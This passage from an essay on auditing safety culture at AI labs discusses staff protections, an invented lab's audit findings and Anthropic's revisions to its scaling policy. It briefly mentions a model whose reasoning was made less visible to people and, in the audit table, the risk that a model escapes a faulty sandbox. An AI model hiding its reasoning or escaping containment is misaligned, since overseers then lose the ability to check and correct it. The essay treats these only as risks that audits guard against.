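The NRC's good opinion of the owner had therefore kept it from getting the evidence that might have changed that opinion. Auditors of AI labs could easily make the same mistake, since spending less time on a lab that did well last year seems efficient. Perhaps they should ask such a lab for less paperwork, but they should still interview as many people and keep the right to follow up anything odd.

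Reports of incidents need interpretation too. California's lawsuit infers OpenAI's culture from 80 incidents, according to ITPro, but the number of incidents a company knows about also depends on how closely it monitors for them, so a lab with no monitoring would know of fewer.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Most of this evidence comes from employees, who may decide it is safer to say nothing. By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak as the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

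On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made more of its reasoning invisible to people. OpenAI investigated the leak. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Greenblatt, whom Balesni says the investigators suspected of the leak. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

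They deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported her mistake within minutes.

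In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI says its investigation found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company says it forgives mistakes made in good faith and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company hadn't approved Signal for such conversations, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the emails in itself.

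The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without exposing secrets or employees' private affairs. The three researchers have an obvious interest in their own version, but they have been fairly specific, while OpenAI hasn't said which information they mishandled or how. Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI can't show what they contained, and the researchers can't show that they were harmless. Korbak calls disappearing messages "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. That may be the custom there, but it is awkward for people whose job is to make AI companies easier to check.

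An auditor could find out whether the dismissals frightened other staff, as Korbak says they did, without deciding whether the dismissals were fair. The auditor could compare how many concerns staff raised in August and in November, and how many employees were in contact with outside evaluators. The auditor could also check how the company had treated people who mishandled information in ways unrelated to safety. If those people usually got a warning, the auditor should ask why these three didn't.

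### Protecting people who talk to auditors

American nuclear companies are expected to provide a "safety conscious work environment". *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, a study by Morrow and colleagues for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes this as one where employees are encouraged to raise concerns with their managers and with the NRC, without fear of harassment or retaliation. The NRC also accepts allegations directly from anyone who works at a plant. In 2010, it received an average of six per site, but 66 from one site. Morrow and colleagues point out that a sharp rise in allegations could mean that staff have lost confidence in the company's own procedures.

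Employees of AI companies have less protection when they talk to an auditor. California's SB 53 covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention private auditors. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create safe harbours, or legal protections, for people who do safety research and audits in good faith. These should also cover employees who answer auditors' questions.

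Until then, most of the protection has to come from the audit contract. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and a company could do this without conceding anything about the dismissals. At the invented lab, the contract could include these terms:

- **Written permission:** before the audit starts, every employee gets a letter saying that talking to the auditor is part of their job. It lists the few things they must not discuss, such as the design of unreleased models, and the approved ways to get in touch.
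- **Private contact:** the company doesn't record who met the auditor or search phones and accounts for messages to them. If it suspects a leak, an outside lawyer does the search and passes on only what concerns the leak.
- **Cover:** the auditor draws most interviewees by lot, so that an interview doesn't mark anyone out as a critic.
- **Small groups:** the auditor doesn't publish results for fewer than ten people. The lab has only a handful of training leads, and "one lead told us" would identify someone.
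- **Dismissals:** for a year after the audit, the company can't dismiss an employee without giving written reasons, and the board's risk committee reviews the case if the person asks.

Drawing names by lot is especially useful because it helps hide who volunteered to speak. If the auditor interviews only the five people who volunteer, a manager who sees someone leave the interview room can infer that they had something to report. If the auditor also interviews 40 people chosen by lot, only five of the 45 interviewees are volunteers, and a manager who assumes that a particular interviewee complained will be wrong about 89% of the time.

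The last term applies to all employees because the company isn't supposed to know whom the auditor interviewed. It doesn't prevent dismissals, since a company must be able to dismiss an employee who sells its secrets, even one who has recently complained about safety. But the company has to state its reasons while people can still check them.

Another approach is to have people report to somebody who has no power over them. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before it shares the reports with the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. An industry body could offer AI researchers something similar. But there are so few AI companies that a description of the model might identify the lab, which could then work out who wrote the report.

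Protecting interviewees is less useful if the auditor can't publish what they say. NPR reports that OpenAI has a process for giving its outside assessors official statements about things they learned informally. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo Research heard from staff, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

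In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit evaluator Transluce promises a further safeguard: it will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public report, but the board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full version. This arrangement would suit an audit of norms. The public might read that the company had refused to confirm a finding about how managers treat objectors, while the directors would read the finding itself. The auditor would still have to leave out anything that could identify an interviewee, because directors talk to managers.

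The auditor should also come back a year later to see what happened to the people they interviewed. Comparing departure rates won't help much, because if a tenth of the staff leave every year, four or five of the 45 interviewees would be expected to go, and losing seven could easily be chance. The auditor should instead call the ones who left and ask them why, and look at pay rises and promotions among those who stayed, since a manager who wants to punish someone for talking can usually do it without firing them.

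## How written rules and practice drift apart, and how to correct them

An auditor who returns after a year needs to know whether the lab has fixed the problems the first audit found. If the first report only advised the lab to "strengthen its response to concerns", nobody can tell. Government auditors in the United States write a finding in four parts: the rule that applied, what happened, why it happened, and the harm it did or could do. A lab can then add a fix, a person responsible for it, a deadline and a retest.

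Finding the cause deserves the most work because the repair depends on it. At the invented lab, training leads started three runs last year with objections unanswered, and all three objectors were in their first year. Suppose the auditor asks about each run separately, instead of treating that pattern as reason enough to order a training course on respecting new colleagues.

### A finding on the three ignored objections

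The finding could begin: "Clause 2 forbids a training lead to start a large run while an objection to it is unanswered. Leads started three such runs last year, out of 12 that drew a logged objection. A model could have escaped from a faulty sandbox during any of them." The rest fits in a table:

| | March run | June run | September run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lead did | Knew that clause 2 applied, but started anyway because a launch was four days off | Counted a $400,000 run as a separate experiment, so not "large" | Ignored a new colleague's objection without a second thought |
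| What colleagues thought | It was wrong, and two of them said so | They disagreed about whether clause 2 applied | Nobody minded |
| Cause | A breach of the rule | A badly drafted rule | A norm that staff no longer share |
| Repair | The lead explains the breach to all research staff, and the scheduling system blocks runs with open objections | The board amends clause 3, so that one team's runs within 30 days count as one | The log hides objectors' names until somebody has answered them |
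| Owner | Computing manager | Head of safety | Head of research |
| Deadline | Two weeks | Six weeks | Three months |
| Retest | Post a dummy objection and try to start a run | Ask 20 staff to classify five borderline plans | Survey staff about newcomers' objections |

The lab's own copy should give a person's name beside each job title, because a vacant post can't fix anything.

Applying these repairs to the wrong cases would do harm. If the board had loosened clause 2 after the March run, leads would have learned that breaking a rule gets it changed. Punishing the June lead would mean punishing someone for reading an unclear sentence differently. Reprimanding the September lead would be fair under the rule, but it would puzzle the colleagues who would have done the same. They would probably learn to post a quick reply to newcomers and carry on as before.

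The September problem is also the hardest to retest, since newcomers may raise only two or three objections in the next six months. A survey can give an answer sooner. The auditor describes the same objection to all 120 research staff, but tells half of them that it came from a first-year researcher and the other half that it came from someone with five years' experience. If 51 out of 60 would wait for the experienced colleague and only 24 out of 60 for the newcomer, the gap is 45 percentage points. After the repair, the auditor can repeat the survey with a new scenario. Chance alone can produce a gap of about 15 points in groups of this size, so a gap of 10 in the repeat survey would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that staff now treat everyone alike.

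If staff turn out to have good reasons for discounting newcomers' objections, the board should narrow the rule openly rather than keep a clause that everyone ignores.

The lab also has to decide what work can continue in the meantime. Delaying some work until the company complies in key areas suits this finding best of the options that Homewood and colleagues consider. The lab could keep training while the board discusses clause 3, but it shouldn't start another large run until the scheduling system can block one. Adding that ability should take only days.

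Companies often have to choose between fixing their conduct and fixing the rule. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's safety framework. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. The rule may well have been badly drafted, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing a lapse that outsiders might never have noticed. But a company reviewing itself will be more comfortable finding fault with the rule than with its own conduct, which is a reason to have an outsider confirm the cause.

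Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now sets out a fuller procedure. The company promises to investigate staff reports of noncompliance promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and update the board every quarter. The clause sets no deadline for the correction and doesn't require a retest, though both would be easy to add. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. The review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic investigated every report without judging whether it had fixed anything.

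### Rules that are kept for show

Some gaps between rules and practice persist because they are useful, as the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). An organisation needs investors, customers and governments to consider it respectable, so it adopts the rules and departments that people expect of a respectable organisation, whether or not these help with the work. Following the rules strictly might even interfere with the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations avoid this conflict by decoupling their formal structure from their daily work. They keep the structure visible, let staff work as they see fit, and avoid looking closely at the results. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

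A decoupled objection log would reassure the lab's customers and have no effect on when runs start.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, warned in *The Audit Society* (1997) that more auditing, the seemingly natural remedy, can go wrong in another way. In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could seldom judge the medicine or the teaching directly, so they examined each organisation's own systems for controlling quality. Organisations responded by creating records and targets that an auditor could easily check. Some kept these apart from the real work, as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted. In others, the targets changed the work itself, as people began to do whatever would look good in an audit. Power called this colonisation.

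The objection norm is vulnerable to this because an auditor can easily check whether each objection got a reply within two days, but not whether the person who replied understood the danger. If managers start to reward fast replies, people will reply quickly even when they don't understand it. Holden Karnofsky, who led this year's rewrite of the RSP at Anthropic, has the same worry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that people who have to implement a safeguard they think is unreasonable may try hard to meet its letter and not its spirit.

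A study of surgery shows how large the gap can get. Surgical teams are supposed to stop before the first incision and go through a safety checklist together. For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Shauna Levy and colleagues had observers watch 142 operations at a children's hospital. According to the hospital's records, the teams complied with this part of the checklist every time, but the observers found that no team completed all of it. On average, teams carried out 4 of the 13 checks. They confirmed the patient's name and the procedure in 99% of operations and asked about antibiotics in 97%, but carried out each of the other checks in fewer than 60%.

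The evidence comes from only one hospital, and the observers may have missed checks made silently. Still, an auditor with only the records would have reported perfect compliance.

A perfect record is therefore one sign of decoupling an auditor can look for. The timing of replies is another. Leads had 9 replies in time last year. If 7 of those had appeared in the last hour before a run was due to start, people were probably writing them to clear the run. The auditor should also ask when the rule last led to a delayed run, a waiver or an argument. A year without any of these could mean that nobody had a serious worry, but it could also mean that the rule has no effect on the work. Another bad sign is if staff can recite clause 2 but can't remember a time when it changed what someone did.

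Having one document for regulators and another for staff is more ambiguous. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its RSP, to meet its legal obligations. Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the company will write one version for the law and another "for real" (thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the compliance framework is weaker than the RSP and contains nothing binding about models that Anthropic uses internally, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic says it wants to keep the RSP focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that it deals with other legal requirements elsewhere. That is reasonable, but if Calvin is right, California can enforce only the weaker document. An auditor should find out which document Anthropic's staff use when they make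 decisions.

Even a rule that a company adopted for show can be useful, because people can invoke it. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found some evidence of this in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), a study of government repression from 1976 to 1999. Many governments had signed human rights treaties for show, and signing didn't generally make them behave better. But governments did behave better where their countries had closer links to international campaign groups, which could draw on the standing the treaties had given human rights.

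Karnofsky describes a more cooperative version at Anthropic. To stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons, the company needed work from many departments, each with its own priorities. The RSP gave everyone a stated goal, and he believes Anthropic wouldn't have done as well without something like it. At the invented lab, a nervous first-year researcher could similarly quote clause 1 to a training lead. That is a good reason to keep a neglected rule while trying to revive it, but only if people can quote it safely. If people who object get poor performance reviews, the rule mostly reassures outsiders.

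### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

A company can also close the gap by changing its rule to match what it is prepared to do. Anthropic did so on 24 February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*.

The original policy of 2023 consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe the main changes:

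| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic can't put adequate safeguards in place | It pauses development and deployment | It makes no general commitment to pause |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic's own commitments | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| If rivals have weaker safeguards | A footnote let Anthropic lower its own | Anthropic starts from a lower level, and raises it if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
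| Plans | Broad standards that Anthropic had barely defined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific, non-binding public goals |
| Reporting | Mostly about particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |

Anthropic kept the safeguards that it already had.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version of its policy, it gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that if careful developers stopped while others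 carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This seems the best argument for the change, because a rule that rewards a company for not noticing danger is badly drafted, even if it looks strict.

Critics saw the change to Anthropic's RSP as a broken promise. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said that the RSP bound the company, and argued that a policy the company can change at any time is not a commitment. Another wrote that people had chosen careers based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, though he accepts that Anthropic was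 responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked the company for admitting the change in advance but thought that it had made future promises harder to trust, including those between labs and governments. Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports and roadmap but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could grow without any single moment setting off an alarm (Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*).

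Williams and Freund were hostile at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a commitment that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

OpenAI had already made a similar change in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI kept its requirements and added an exception like the one Anthropic used to have in its footnote, before Anthropic removed the requirement itself. Both companies gave the same basic reason, that a developer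 can't be expected to hold back alone. If every company reserves this right, one company lowering its standards could lead the others to lower theirs.

### Whether writing it down helped

As long as Anthropic's commitment was manageable, putting it in writing seems to have made it easier to defend. Staff could cite the text, and in May 2025 the company activated the third of its safety levels, with a burden it considers reasonable.

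But Karnofsky writes that some colleagues read the text as requiring this level to stop even sophisticated employees from stealing a model, while others didn't. Anthropic settled the question by amending the policy so that the level didn't have to cover such employees, in the same month that it activated the safeguards. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users, and that few employees would be capable of such a theft. That may be right, but it is awkward to narrow a standard just as it takes effect.

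Writing the commitment down also made it easier to remove. Under the policy's current procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. An unwritten understanding that Anthropic doesn't train models it can't make safe would have had no repeal procedure. But it could have lapsed without an announcement, leaving critics no date, old text or official reasons to argue about.

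Anthropic seems to have had both a written commitment and an unwritten one. If the commenter's memory is accurate, many employees believed the company had made a stricter promise than the written one, which had contained an exception from the start. Codifying a norm doesn't guarantee that people will learn the codified version. An auditor could have noticed the discrepancy in 2024 by asking 20 employees under what conditions Anthropic might continue without the safeguards.

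The revision soon mattered, because on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, judging by what it expects from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Karnofsky had written in February that the old policy would have required protection against state-backed thieves at a threshold of this kind. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. Under the new text, Anthropic has to do more security research, monitor its own development work closely and publish reports, but doesn't have to pause.

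Twenty days later, Amodei (2026) nevertheless announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) also reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The old norm of caution may have persisted after the written rule ended, or the chief executive may have made a single careful decision. Either way, Anthropic would not be in breach if it didn't delay the model after that. Amodei hopes to formalise the company's recent voluntary steps over time.

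### When to check again

Brundage and colleagues would supplement the occasional thorough audit of culture with extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and with software that monitors fast-changing things such as system settings. At the invented lab, this might mean:

| What to check | How often | How |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of the sandbox and scheduling system | Continuously | Software alerts the head of safety to any change |
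| Quality of replies to objections | Monthly | Somebody outside the training team rereads them |
| What staff expect of one another | Quarterly | 30 randomly chosen staff answer a five-minute survey |
| The whole arrangement | Yearly | The outside auditor repeats the full audit |

The quarterly survey is meant to detect a collapse in expectations between audits, although its sample is too small to detect a slight decline. If the share of staff who think that runs should wait fell from 80% to 40%, typically 12 respondents would be in favour instead of 24.

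Scheduling reviews by date works poorly for some risks. In METR's example framework, a developer runs quick tests each time a model's effective computing power doubles, and again before the model gets new tools or more teams can use it. The developer also repeats its full risk assessment for its most capable public models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and reassesses the framework at least once a year.

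Norms need trigger events too, and these should be times when staff might learn something new about what their colleagues or managers want. The lab should run the short survey early if it brings a launch forward, if somebody who raised an objection leaves or loses their job, or if the head of research grants a waiver. It should also run the survey early when AI agents start writing the replies, because people may then stop reading them.

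The rules can change between audits. Anthropic published four versions of its RSP in the policy's first 29 months and then five in less than five months, from February to July 2026. An auditor reviewing decisions from 2026 would have to compare each one with the version in force when it was made.

### What a change log should keep

The auditor needs the old texts and their dates for that. They also need to know the reasons for a change to judge whether it was wise.

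Anthropic's change log is good but uneven. The July 2026 entry explains why the company redefined its threshold for AI-driven progress. Staff had asked whether the threshold would count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic decided that it wouldn't, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". This explanation lets later readers understand the problem and disagree with the solution. The February entry, which covers a complete rewrite, is only two sentences long and refers readers to a web page for the reasoning. That reasoning should be in the log itself, because web pages can disappear.

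Anthropic does better with its roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and target date of each retired goal. For example, in February the company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards by January 2027 at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Because the original wording is still there, anyone can check whether Anthropic made the goal easier before declaring it complete.

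The invented lab's entry for its June problem might read:

- **Change:** in clause 3, "Runs that belong to the same experiment count as one run" becomes "Runs by the same team within 30 days count as one run."
- **Reason:** in June, a lead treated three related $400,000 runs as separate experiments and started one with an objection unanswered. Staff disagreed about whether the old wording allowed this.
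- **Rejected alternative:** lowering the limit to $400,000, which would have covered about 70 routine runs a year.
- **Objection:** two leads think that 30 days is too long for small teams.
- **Reconsider if:** teams start to divide an experiment between them to stay under the limit.

Recording the reasons for a rule matters most when the rule came from an unwritten norm, because the people who remember the reasons will eventually leave. For example, Clause 1 includes a sentence that lets people object without proving that anything will go wrong. The drafters included it because the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had been expected to prove their case. A future board that didn't know this could easily delete the sentence, thinking it invites frivolous objections.
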